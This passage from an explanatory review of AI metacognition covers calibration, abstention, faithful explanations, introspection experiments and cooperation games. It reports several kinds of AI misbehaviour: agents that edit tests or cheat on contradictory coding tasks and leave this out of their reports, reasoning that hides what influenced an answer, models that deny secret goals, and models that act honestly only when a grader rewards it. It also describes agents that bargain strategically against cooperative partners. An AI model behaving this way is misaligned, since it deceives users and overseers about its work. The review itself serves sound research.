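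In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 larger programming tasks and estimated their chances of success again after every step. As they worked, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Only four of the ten models discriminated significantly better at the end than at the start. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others, which makes it less likely that the first two experiments understated what reasoning models can do. Barkan and colleagues had switched off extended reasoning in those experiments so that models could not solve a task before estimating their chances.

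Later models have shown similar weaknesses. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three leading models from late 2025 as coding agents, which carry out programming work over many steps. For each of 100 difficult tasks, one copy of a model attempted the task, and other copies estimated its chance of success before, during and after the attempt. In a further condition, the researchers told the reviewing copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The AUROC columns show how well the estimates separated successes from failures, where 0.5 is chance.

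| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate after the attempt | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Estimates made before work started were slightly more informative than estimates made when reviewing the finished code. With only 100 tasks, the difference is not statistically significant for any one model, but it is in the same direction for all three. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that seeing plausible code makes the reviewer more confident. On one task, a new dark-mode setting for a web browser, the estimate before the attempt was 45%, with the comment that the exact name of a setting would be hard to find. After the attempt, the estimate rose to 82%, although the code failed.

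Doubt in the middle of a task was no more useful. Confidence fell during 97% of Claude's attempts and 71% of GPT's, but it fell about as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed. Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence, but for GPT it lowered confidence in good and bad code equally, so a simple statistical correction to the original estimates would have worked better. For the other two models, confidence fell further when the code was bad, though these differences could be due to chance.

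The results suggest that agreement between models provides little reassurance. Before the attempts, the three models, which come from different companies, agreed on whether a task would succeed 87% of the time, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Optimism is a simpler explanation for this agreement than blind spots shared through similar training. Gemini's estimates before the attempts averaged 99%, and models that predict success on nearly every task will nearly always agree, whatever their particular weaknesses. When the models looked for bugs, agreement fell to 44% and 38% of the shared predictions were right. Having one company's model review another's work doesn't solve the problem, since the reviewers were overconfident in that arrangement too.

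In a new situation, early results are often the best evidence of how well a system is doing. The second system in the example expects one mistake in 20 answers, and after the change it makes five. If it found out which answers were wrong, it could soon correct its confidence. Cash and colleagues tested people and language models on trivia and on interpreting hand-drawn pictures, and asked for their confidence before and after each task. According to Barkan and colleagues' summary, the models' predictions were about as accurate as people's or better, but many models were more overconfident afterwards than beforehand. Liu and colleagues add in their survey that the models, unlike people, struggled to adjust their confidence to how they had performed. The gains in the contract experiment suggest that this weakness is not universal, at least when a model has an explicit record of its failures.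 However, no model in that experiment fully corrected its overconfidence.

### More reasoning and less abstention

A model that reasons for longer before answering has more opportunity to detect a problem. The evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning improves its self-assessment.

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, with more than 35,000 that have no definite answer as written. Some rest on a false assumption, and others lack a necessary fact. For example, nobody can say how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without knowing its weight. A model passed if it expressed uncertainty, pointed out the problem, asked for clarification or said that it did not know. Another language model marked the responses and agreed with human markers 88% of the time. Model size made almost no difference, even between versions of Llama with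 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and their abstention was worse even in mathematics and science, where such training usually helps. When one of them had a larger reasoning budget, it answered more of the ordinary questions correctly, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. It often invented the missing information.

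Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that models fail to abstain because training rewards only correct answers. In the earlier example, this would be a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a blank. Answering then has a higher expected score than leaving a blank whenever there is any chance of being right, so a system that learns from the scores will learn to guess. If they are right, the failure comes partly from the incentives in training, and better monitoring alone would not remove it.

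The findings are limited because the comparison involved only two reasoning models, and all 20 models date from early 2025 or before. An unanswerable question also isn't necessarily unfamiliar, because a sum with a missing number may otherwise be ordinary. But both kinds of question require the system to notice that its usual method does not apply.

Sha and colleagues, in *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models*, found a related problem on questions that do have answers. In five experiments with 17 models, larger models reasoned better, but their confidence didn't distinguish right from wrong inferences any better. In some families, the smallest models did this best. They attribute this pattern to long, deterministic chains of reasoning, which improve the answers but hinder accurate self-evaluation. This fits the experience with coding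 agents, where reviewers became more confident after seeing coherent work. A model may likewise become more confident in an answer after writing a long argument for it, even if the answer is wrong.

*Thinking Out Loud* (2025) reports a seemingly opposite result, that training in reasoning can improve the calibration of stated confidence on reasoning-heavy tasks. The two findings are compatible because training could improve a model's calibration while making its confidence more uniform across right and wrong answers, with the first system in the example as the extreme case.

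### Signals that do not change behaviour

The problems so far have mostly been with monitoring, but in other cases the system has a usable warning and does not act on it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer.

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models flawed mathematics problems, such as ones with a missing condition, and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. On the main set of problems, the models did so only 17% to 54% of the time. Some invented the missing condition. Others repeated the same reasoning until they reached their length limit. For example, when a problem used an undefined operation, the model kept returning to what the operation might be.

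Liu, Liu and colleagues then interrupted the models partway through their reasoning and asked for an answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had reasoned in circles, it could at some point correctly say that the problem was unsolvable. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. By the end of the reasoning, most of the probes could tell solvable from unsolvable problems with over 80% accuracy. This information was apparently too weak to stop the models from answering.

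A similar gap appears on ordinary questions. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to rate their chance of success before and after answering. Higher ratings went with higher accuracy, but the models did not consistently reason for longer when their confidence was low. Steyvers and Peters describe how information is also lost when models state their confidence. Confidence calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to its words usually separates right from wrong answers better than the confidence it states.

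These results seem to conflict with the contract experiment, in which models acted rationally on their estimates. The difference may arise because Barkan and colleagues asked for an estimate and a decision together and stated the gains and losses, whereas a model solving a mathematics problem is not prompted to connect its doubts with its next step. In their survey, Liu and colleagues likewise note that models used their confidence effectively in an artificial game, and suggest that the ability may depend on the task.

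Expressed doubt can also be useful during reasoning. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues studied models that learn from a version of themselves given extra information, which made that version express less uncertainty. The resulting models wrote shorter reasoning but could do worse at mathematics, and they attribute the decline to the loss of expressed uncertainty. This suggests that some of the doubt a model expresses while reasoning affects what it does next, even if its final answer doesn't show that doubt.

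### Adding the missing control

If a model produces a useful signal but doesn't act on it, a developer can build a system that does. Liu, Liu and colleagues used their probes to detect signs that a problem was unsolvable, then encouraged the model to abstain. Abstention on the flawed problems rose from between 17% and 54% to between 61% and 78%, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 2.5 percentage points. But the probes were trained on 2,000 pairs of problems from the same collection, so the gain shows that a monitor can catch familiar kinds of flaw, but not how well it would catch new ones.

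Instructions alone can help too. *Think²* (2026) describes prompts that take a model through planning, monitoring and evaluation, a cycle from educational psychology. The prompts tripled the rate at which models successfully corrected themselves, though requiring the whole cycle every time could burden models that weren't trained in reasoning. Other designs add a separate component. Johnson and colleagues mention one called MUSE, which estimates its probability of succeeding at a task, but they do not report how well it performs.

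Cao and colleagues provide the most detailed test of added control on a recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their system works as follows:

1. Before starting, the model rates how likely it is to be able to solve the problem, without doing any of the work.
2. It solves the problem and rates its confidence in the answer.
3. A small classifier uses the two ratings to decide whether to accept the answer or try again.
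4. On a new attempt, the model has access to its earlier answers and its reasons for doubting them, but not to its earlier reasoning, which might lead it into the same mistake.
5. If there are several attempts, a separate step chooses one of the answers.

On 1,859 difficult questions in science, programming and visual reasoning, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9%. The gains were largest on the hardest problems. In programming, accuracy rose from 55.0% to 74.6% on the most difficult problems but fell slightly on the easy ones.

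Part of this gain comes from making more than one attempt. When the same model made four attempts at every question and combined them without using its confidence, it reached 53.7% and cost $1.42 per question. The metacognitive system averaged 2.4 attempts and cost $0.78. Confidence-based control thus seems to have added about three percentage points, less than the headline gain, and cut the cost by nearly half.

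In the last step of the procedure, Cao and colleagues hid the confidence ratings from the component that chose between answers, because ratings for different attempts at the same problem were often similar and did not reliably identify the best attempt. The ratings were useful for identifying hard problems, but much less useful for identifying which of the model's answers was right. A model could judge a problem's difficulty largely from the problem itself, with little monitoring of its own reasoning.

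The classifier learned from 100 problems that did not appear in the tests, so its rule evidently carries over to new questions. However, those problems covered the same broad areas as the tests did, namely text, code and images. The rule depends on a stable relation between the model's ratings and its accuracy. If an unfamiliar environment lowered the accuracy but not the ratings, the classifier would accept wrong answers, as the second system did.

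## Whether a self-monitoring system would explain itself faithfully

People often want to know why an AI system made a decision, and a system that monitors its own thinking seems well suited to explaining it. Liu and colleagues describe the hope that people could simply ask a model about its beliefs, goals and thought processes, instead of using complex procedures to analyse its internal workings. Johnson and colleagues conclude that wise AI would probably be more explainable, since according to all theories of human self-explanation, people need metacognition to justify their decisions. But the theories differ on what a justification is, and therefore on what users would gain from better metacognition.

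### Faithful, plausible and constraining explanations

Suppose a company uses an AI system to choose between two job applicants, Anna and Ben, and the system picks Anna. It did so only because it read her application first. Anna also happens to have more experience. The system could explain its choice in two ways:

- "I read Anna's application first." This is faithful, because it reports what actually produced the decision. But it is a terrible reason for hiring someone, and would alarm the company.
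- "Anna has more experience." This is plausible, because it is true of Anna and a sensible reason to hire her. But it is not faithful, because her experience had no effect on the choice.

The appeal to experience could still be useful if it constrained what the system did next. Suppose the system stores this explanation and from then on picks the more experienced applicant, whatever the order. The company can then predict the system's choices and object to the rule if it is a bad one. If the system instead keeps picking whoever comes first, the explanation is merely plausible. In both cases, the explanation is still false about Anna's case.

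Ben needs a faithful explanation to find out that the system treated him unfairly, and an engineer needs one to fix the fault. A manager planning next year's recruitment may care more about whether the system will stick to its stated rule. An explanation that is only plausible helps none of them, and may lead them to stop looking for the real cause.

The company can test whether the system's explanation is faithful by swapping the order of the two applications. If the system now picks Ben, the order affected its choice, and any explanation that leaves out the order is at best incomplete.

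### Observations or stories

Johnson and colleagues describe two theories of how people explain themselves. According to the first, people report what they observe in their own minds. For example, a forecaster might become less confident because she realises how little she knows about a subject. If that realisation was conscious, she can report it. She only has to decide which of the many things she observed were the most relevant causes. If AI systems worked this way, more accurate introspection should make their explanations more faithful.

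The other theory comes from *The Mind Is Flat* (2018) by Nick Chater, one of Johnson's co-authors. Chater argues that the mind holds no hidden reasons for people to discover by looking inward. They see what they have done and work backwards to a likely cause, so their reports are stories. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites classic research in which people confabulated, meaning that they made up explanations of their own behaviour, so there is evidence that this happens at least some of the time. Johnson and colleagues accept that if this theory is right, the most one can hope for from AI is more useful stories. Better metacognition might help the hiring system tell a more coherent story about Anna, but the story might still not mention the order of the applications.

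The system's story about itself can still be true. For example, it could look through its past decisions, find that it nearly always picked the first applicant, and report this correctly. But an auditor with the same records could reach the same conclusion. In practice, the theories differ on whether the system has introspection, meaning knowledge of its own internal states that an outside observer of its behaviour would lack. If it doesn't, a company may get equally faithful explanations from the auditor.

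### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. What a model has written affects what it writes next, so this differs somewhat from a person recalling her reasons. When the answer depends on the written steps, a reader can follow the reasoning without the model having to introspect. Lanham and colleagues tested this dependence in Claude models by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found it varied considerably between tasks.

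The answer may also depend on something that the written steps leave out. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) measured how often this happens by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as an answer suggested by the user. When a hint changed a model's answer, the study checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. This is the same idea as swapping the applications. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily candid. When reinforcement learning (training by reward) led models to exploit hints more, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

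Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download), including DeepSeek-R1 again, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The share of influential hints that the models acknowledged ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its result better than its size did. The low figures from 2025 therefore do not hold for every model, and developers seem able to influence faithfulness. But the figures are imprecise, because it is often unclear whether a passage acknowledges a hint. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

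How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Models acknowledged only 53.9% of the hints that appealed to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Young also describes Cornish and Rogers's study of logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If the model were tracking what influenced it, it should have acknowledged both kinds. It may instead mention a hint when there is something to object to.

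Planted hints are artificial, but similar problems occur without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give inconsistent justifications on ordinary questions. A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, say yes again when asked the reverse, and support each answer with a different argument. At least one of the arguments is wrong, and the pattern suggests that something other than the arguments, such as a preference for saying yes, produced both answers. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely.

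These findings could mean that the models have no access to what influenced them, or that they have access and leave it out. Young found some evidence that they leave it out. Young searched for keywords and found that the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only about 28.6% of the time. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the influence and suppress it. But final answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning, so brevity could explain some of the difference.

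### Testing for introspection

To show that a model can introspect, researchers have to rule out that it is inferring its answers from public information. In an early attempt, *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than another model given equal information. It could, which suggests that it has some private knowledge. But Singh and colleagues point out that the model needed special training for this and might simply have simulated its own response. A model that does this might predict a decision without being able to explain it, just as a person can predict that a joke will make her laugh by imagining someone telling it, without knowing why it is funny.

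Song and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter standard, which Singh and colleagues also describe. It requires a model to report on itself more reliably than an outsider could by any method that uses the same amount of computation or less. Song and colleagues found that some apparent successes did not meet it.

The evidence closest to a real explanation concerns how models weigh the factors in a decision. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, to make choices using particular weights. When choosing a flat, for instance, a model might have to give natural light a lot of weight and rent very little. The weights were random, so the models could not guess them from common sense. The researchers then asked each model how much weight it gave to each factor and compared the answers with its choices. The correlation between reported and actual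 weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. GPT-4o's reports therefore accounted for about 29% of the variation in its actual weights. Training on examples of accurate reports made both models' reports more accurate.

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models can describe tendencies they acquired in training. For example, a model trained to take risks might describe itself as a risk-taker. Such results count against the view that models can only produce plausible stories about themselves. But these descriptions may draw on stored facts about the model rather than observations of a particular decision. Stored facts would reveal that the hiring system tends to favour the first applicant, but not whether it did so in Anna's case.

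Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tried to test monitoring while a model was still arriving at an answer. They gave two models questions with a false claim attached, such as that the capital of France is New York. As a model reasoned, they measured how easily they could decode each competing answer, Paris or New York, from its activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. They called this the dominance of a belief. Dominance evidently affected the final answer, because strengthening one of the two beliefs steered that answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases. The models then saw examples labelled by how dominant a belief had been, and had to predict the label for new cases. They often did much better than chance, and the researchers concluded that models can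 monitor and report their beliefs.

Singh and colleagues found a simpler explanation. They trained basic classifiers to predict the same labels from two names, such as "France" and "Rome", without access to the rest of the question or the model's reasoning. With three possible labels, random guessing would be right a third of the time. The models had been right 42% to 54% of the time, depending on the model and the belief, and the classifiers were right 50% to 57% of the time. Singh and colleagues suspect that the labels partly reflect how common a name is. The comparison was uneven, because the classifiers had up to 450 examples to learn from and the models had 30. But the result shows that a model could have succeeded without observing its own beliefs.

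Johnson and colleagues rely on an older experiment of this type to argue that models have rudimentary metacognition. In that experiment, Ji-An and colleagues (2025) labelled sentences about right and wrong conduct according to the activations they produced in a model, and the model learned to predict the labels. When Singh and colleagues used labels that still came from the activations but no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label. This suggests that the model had been judging the sentences rather than observing its own activations.

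### Detecting a planted concept

Researchers can avoid this problem by changing a model's internal state without changing the text it reads. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did so with Claude models in the following way:

1. Record the model's activations when someone asks it about a particular word, such as "dust".
2. Subtract its average activations for other words. What remains is a pattern that represents the concept.
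3. Tell the model that researchers may inject "thoughts" into its mind, and ask whether it detects one.
4. Add the pattern to the activations while the model answers.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then identified the concept correctly. A model that had already mentioned the concept could have discovered it by reading its own answer. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. None of the standard Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 trials with no injection. The injections also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards yes does not explain the result.

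On this evidence, at least some reports depend directly on internal states, which is hard to explain if self-reports are only stories. But the ability is unreliable. In one failed trial, the injected concept was "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection. Even the successful reports contained details that Lindsey could not verify, such as descriptions of how the thought felt. A single report can therefore combine an observation with a story, and a user could not easily separate them.

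In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers wrote part of the model's reply themselves and included an irrelevant word, such as "bread". When they asked about the word, the model called it an accident. But if they had also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, it accepted the word as intentional. The model seems to have checked its earlier state to decide whether it had meant to say the word. A faithful explanation would require this sort of check, although here the researchers used it to give the model a false belief about its intentions.

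*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how open-weight models detect injected concepts. One set of internal features responds to the injection and suppresses another set, which would otherwise make the model answer no. Models that have only learned to predict text lack this ability, which appears after training that contrasts preferred answers with rejected ones. The researchers suspected that later training also teaches models to deny having thoughts, so they removed the part of the activations associated with refusing requests. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, this raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. In some of the earlier failures, the model had apparently registered the injection but not reported it.

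Singh and colleagues question what the models detect. An injection makes the model's state unusual, so a model that detected only that something was odd would also pass Lindsey's test. They added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had performed much like Claude in the original test, often reported injections in these trials too. Even when the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, the models could not reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart.

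Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, and they do not claim that models are incapable of introspection. Lindsey also found that Claude models could report an injected concept and still copy out the sentence they were reading, so they did not simply mistake the concept for text. But an injection is easier to distinguish from an ordinary sentence than from an instruction to be obsessed with something. The critique leaves Lindsey's main result intact, since the models did respond to a change in their internal states, but it suggests that they detect that something is unusual rather than observe how their minds work. Explaining a decision, such as why one applicant seemed better than another, requires more than noticing that the concept of dust is unusually active, and neither experiment tested it.

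### Knowing and telling

A system needs accurate self-knowledge to give a faithful report, but it can have that knowledge and still not report it. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave AI agents 20 small programming tasks in which the instructions contradicted a test, so no honest solution could pass every test. For example, the instructions for one task were to ignore punctuation when checking whether a phrase reads the same backwards, but one of the five tests required a program that did not ignore it. An agent cheated if it edited the tests or wrote a program that passed the contradictory one. Each agent submitted a report on its work at the end.

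The two Claude models in the main experiment never cheated. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen in 69% and DeepSeek in 65%. These three models recognised the contradiction in their written reasoning 95% of the time but clearly disclosed it only 27% of the time. Better self-monitoring would have made little difference, because they already had the relevant information. They would not have needed to introspect to find it, since the contradiction was in the task and their response to it was in their written reasoning.

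The instructions were ambiguous, which may excuse some of the cheating. They required the agent to follow the specification but also counted the task as accepted once all the tests passed, so an agent might reasonably have thought passing mattered more. The agent could still have mentioned the contradiction in its report, but a user who read only the report would usually not have learned of it.

### Training models to admit what they did

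If a model has the information but doesn't disclose it, developers can try to train it to be more forthcoming. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half of them, the model first gave a wrong answer. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model always replied honestly.

Li and colleagues then gave the model much longer tasks with a secret goal and told it to keep the goal confidential. In one task, it had to book flights for visitors while secretly choosing only American Airlines, despite the much higher price. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether it had a hidden objective. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of secret goals detected with the share of admissions that were genuine, and has a maximum of 1. The original model always denied having one and scored 0,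 while the trained model scored 0.98. The trained model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its secret goal, depending on the task, while the original revealed none. When the researchers gave the trained model an innocent cover story to use, it revealed just as much in three of the four tasks.

This is an impressive result for such simple training, since none of the 770 conversations concerned secret goals. But the goals were in the model's instructions, so it only had to disclose what they contained. Li and colleagues did not test whether this method would also reveal a goal that a model had acquired through training, which might require introspection. The model disclosed the goal whether or not it had managed to carry it out, so its answers were better evidence about its instructions than about its actions. It was less forthcoming when asked whether it had done harm. The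 training also did not make it less likely to pursue the goal.

A model that readily confesses may also confess to things that are not true. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes experiments on models in which researchers had implanted hidden quirks. For comparison, the researchers also questioned a model that had learned from a teacher without a quirk. It gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession about maximising user engagement and collecting data, although nobody had implanted anything of the kind. The details depended largely on how the researchers phrased the question. False confessions were rare in the experiments by Li and colleagues, at 0% to 1%, but there the researchers could check each confession against the instructions. A developer investigating an unknown goal has nothing to check a confession against, and so can treat it only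 as a lead to investigate.

A further difficulty is that rewarding honest reports may teach the model to be honest only when it expects a reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a model from the same line as OpenAI's o3 that had undergone extensive reinforcement learning. When the grader explicitly rewarded honesty, the model broke an explicit promise 9% of the time, far less often than when it had reason to think that breaking the promise would be rewarded. Its willingness to falsify a report similarly depended on the grader. Honest answers during training would therefore be weak evidence that such a model would be honest when it thought nobody was grading it.

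### Holding a system to its explanation

If the theory of stories is right, the main remaining benefit of explanations is that they constrain whoever gives them. Johnson and colleagues suggest that people's justifications are often useful even when they are false, because stating a reason constrains what a person thinks and does afterwards. People remember what they have said, and others remind them of it. A language model that starts every conversation afresh doesn't remember its explanations, so they would constrain it only if somebody stored them and gave them back to it.

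Ozer and Nti provide some evidence that a model's statements can do little to constrain its behavior elsewhere. Before the programming tasks, they gave seven models written dilemmas about whether to take a shortcut at work. When the models answered as themselves, they chose the shortcut in only 1 of 700 cases, and GPT-5.6 never chose it. GPT-5.6 then cheated more often than any other model in the main experiment. The dilemmas were in separate conversations, so the model had no record of its answers. But a user who had asked about its principles in advance would have wrongly expected it not to cheat.

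An explicit rule worked much better. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification took priority over any test that contradicted it, the models did not cheat in any of 280 further attempts. The researchers wrote this rule themselves, but the result suggests that a model might also follow a rule taken from one of its own explanations. The company in the example could try this by adding "prefer the applicant with more experience" to the hiring system's instructions, then swapping the order of later applications to see whether the order still affected the outcome. If it didn't, the company could rely on the explanation for future decisions, but Ben would still not know why the system had rejected him.

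## Whether metacognition makes a system more cooperative

A company can plan around its hiring system's decisions if it can hold the system to a stated rule, and partners in a joint project need similar assurance about each other. Johnson and colleagues treat commitment as one of three problems in cooperation, along with understanding what others will do and communicating with them credibly. These problems arise between AI systems, as when self-driving cars negotiate traffic, and between AI systems and people, as in surgery with a robot. People have object-level strategies for all three, and Johnson and colleagues argue that managing those strategies well takes wise metacognition.

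### Understanding, communication and commitment

Suppose a bakery and a mill each use an AI agent to arrange flour deliveries. The bakery's agent must predict whether the mill will deliver on time. It can imagine itself in the mill's place, or assume the mill is rational and work out what would profit the mill most. If the two methods give different predictions, the agent has to decide which to trust. It may also need more information, such as how many lorries the mill has. Johnson and colleagues consider knowledge of a partner's capabilities particularly important for AI, because an AI system could overestimate what people can do.

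Suppose the mill's agent reports a shortage and asks for a higher price. People judge such claims by the source's record and conflicts of interest, and sometimes by examining the argument. Here the first two cues conflict, because the mill's reports have always been accurate but it would profit from exaggerating. Metacognition would help the bakery's agent to weigh these cues and to recognise whether it knows enough about the flour market to evaluate the argument.

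Metacognition seems to help least with commitment. People keep promises partly to avoid punishment or a bad reputation, and partly to avoid shame or guilt. An agent with an accurate model of its own abilities could avoid promising what it cannot deliver, but that model gives it no reason to keep a promise once it would benefit from breaking it. The agent may also lack emotions such as guilt, in which case its partners cannot rely on those emotions to make it keep its word.

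All three skills are just as useful to an agent that wants to exploit its partner. If the bakery's agent understands the mill's position, it can propose a deal that suits both sides, or work out the lowest price a desperate mill would accept. Knowing how the mill's agent judges sources helps it make either a true or a false message convincing. And an agent that understands what makes promises credible can build trust, then betray its partner when the stakes are highest.

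*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes groups of AI agents that shared an objective and could help each other without giving anything up. They had nothing to bargain over, but the private reasoning of OpenAI's o3 contained 373 uses of terms such as "leverage" and "negotiate". The paper attributes o3's failures to deliberate strategy rather than a misunderstanding of the objective. Better metacognition might have helped, since an agent that checked whether bargaining suited the task could have stopped bargaining. GPT-4.1-mini rarely withheld anything on purpose, but its groups still did badly because it made too many mistakes.

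### A public goods game

Researchers often study cooperation with a public goods game, in which each player chooses between keeping money and contributing to a pot that benefits everyone. Suppose four players have 20 tokens each. The organiser multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and shares the result equally, so each player receives

payoff = tokens kept + (1.6 × total tokens given) / 4

If each player gives either everything or nothing, the payoffs are as follows:

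| Number of players who give | Each giver gets | Each keeper gets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

All four players do better if everyone gives than if everyone keeps, but each player gets 12 tokens more by keeping, whatever the others do. For example, if the other three give, she gets 44 by keeping and 32 by giving. So in a single round, a player who reflects carefully on her own payoff will keep her tokens.

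Repetition can reverse this conclusion. Suppose the players give in every round until someone keeps, after which nobody ever gives again. Let δ be the weight that a player puts on the next round relative to the current one. If she cares equally about all her tokens, δ is simply the chance that there will be another round. Her two options are worth:

- Always giving: 32 + 32δ + 32δ² + … = 32 / (1 − δ)
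- Keeping from now on: 44 + 20δ + 20δ² + … = 44 + 20δ / (1 − δ)

Keeping gains her 12 tokens now but loses her 12 in every later round. Giving is therefore at least as good when 32 ≥ 44 − 24δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. With a 75% chance of another round each time, always giving earns her 128 tokens on average and keeping earns her 104. With a 25% chance, giving earns about 43 and keeping about 51.

The answer changes again if everyone knows which round is the last. A selfish player has no reason to give in that round, because nobody can respond afterwards. The others can foresee this and will stop cooperating in the last round whatever the player does, so the player has no reason to give in the round before either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

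Concern for others also affects whether a player gives. Giving 20 tokens leaves the giver 12 worse off and brings the other three players 8 each, or 24 in total. A player who values other people's tokens at least half as much as her own will give even in a single round.

Whether reflection makes a player more cooperative therefore depends on her goals and the setting. Metacognition can help a selfish player cooperate if she has made a mistake, such as treating a repeated game as a single round. If she really is playing a single round, checking her reasoning will only confirm that she should keep her tokens.

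### Wise reasoning in people

Rand, Greene and Nowak reported in 2012 that people who made faster decisions in a public goods game were more likely to cooperate. They concluded that people may cooperate intuitively and that reflection can make them selfish, an interpretation that other researchers dispute. In *Wise Deliberation Sustains Cooperation* (2017), Grossmann, Brienza and Bobocel asked whether the effect depends on how people reflect. Grossmann later co-authored the paper on wise machines.

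The researchers ran three online experiments in which people in groups of four could contribute some of a small bonus (40 cents in the first two experiments) to a common pot. They doubled the pot and divided it equally. Each group played only once.

In the first experiment, 634 people recalled a recent conflict with a friend and answered 22 questions about how they had thought about it, such as whether they had considered other perspectives or looked for a compromise. Their answers gave a score for wise reasoning. The researchers told some people to decide within 10 seconds and others to wait at least 10 seconds. Among people with low scores, those who had to wait gave less than those who decided quickly, although this drop was only borderline significant (p = 0.051). People with high scores showed no such drop, and the effect of waiting differed significantly between low and high scorers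 (p = 0.019). Wise reasoners were no more generous than others when they decided quickly.

The second experiment tried to change how people reflected. Some of the 547 participants thought about the decision in the first person, while the rest used the third person and their own name, as if observing themselves. People who took longer gave less in the first-person group, but time and giving were not significantly related in the observer group. The third experiment, with 464 people, found the same pattern using only a banner at the top of each page, which read either "here and now" or "bird's-eye view". The effects were small to moderate, with a Cohen's d (a difference measured in standard deviations) between 0.17 and 0.44.

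These results support the idea that the kind of reflection matters, not just the amount. But they show only that an observer's perspective can prevent a decline in giving, not that it makes people more generous. The evidence about time is mostly correlational, and people who took longer may have been more torn to begin with. In the third experiment, which randomly assigned some people to wait, neither the wait nor its combination with the banner had a significant direct effect on contributions. Ten seconds is little time to deliberate, and the participants were online workers, some of whom probably knew such games.

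It is also unclear whether the observer's perspective worked by improving people's thinking or by reminding them of values they already held. In the third experiment, people who mentioned moral concerns or shared interests among their reasons gave more, and these reasons statistically accounted for the banner's effect. An AI system with good metacognition but no concern for others might take the same perspective and find no reason to give.

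### Early experiments with reasoning models

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested whether language models follow the pattern that Rand and colleagues described. In their public goods game, each of four players had 100 points to give or keep, and the researchers doubled the contributions. GPT-4o gave in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it first had to write 15 steps of reasoning. Five or six steps were enough to produce most of the decline. In another condition, asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first response, consider the outcomes and answer again reduced its cooperation by 58%.

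They then compared models with and without built-in reasoning, using 100 trials for each game. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player version of the same problem. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

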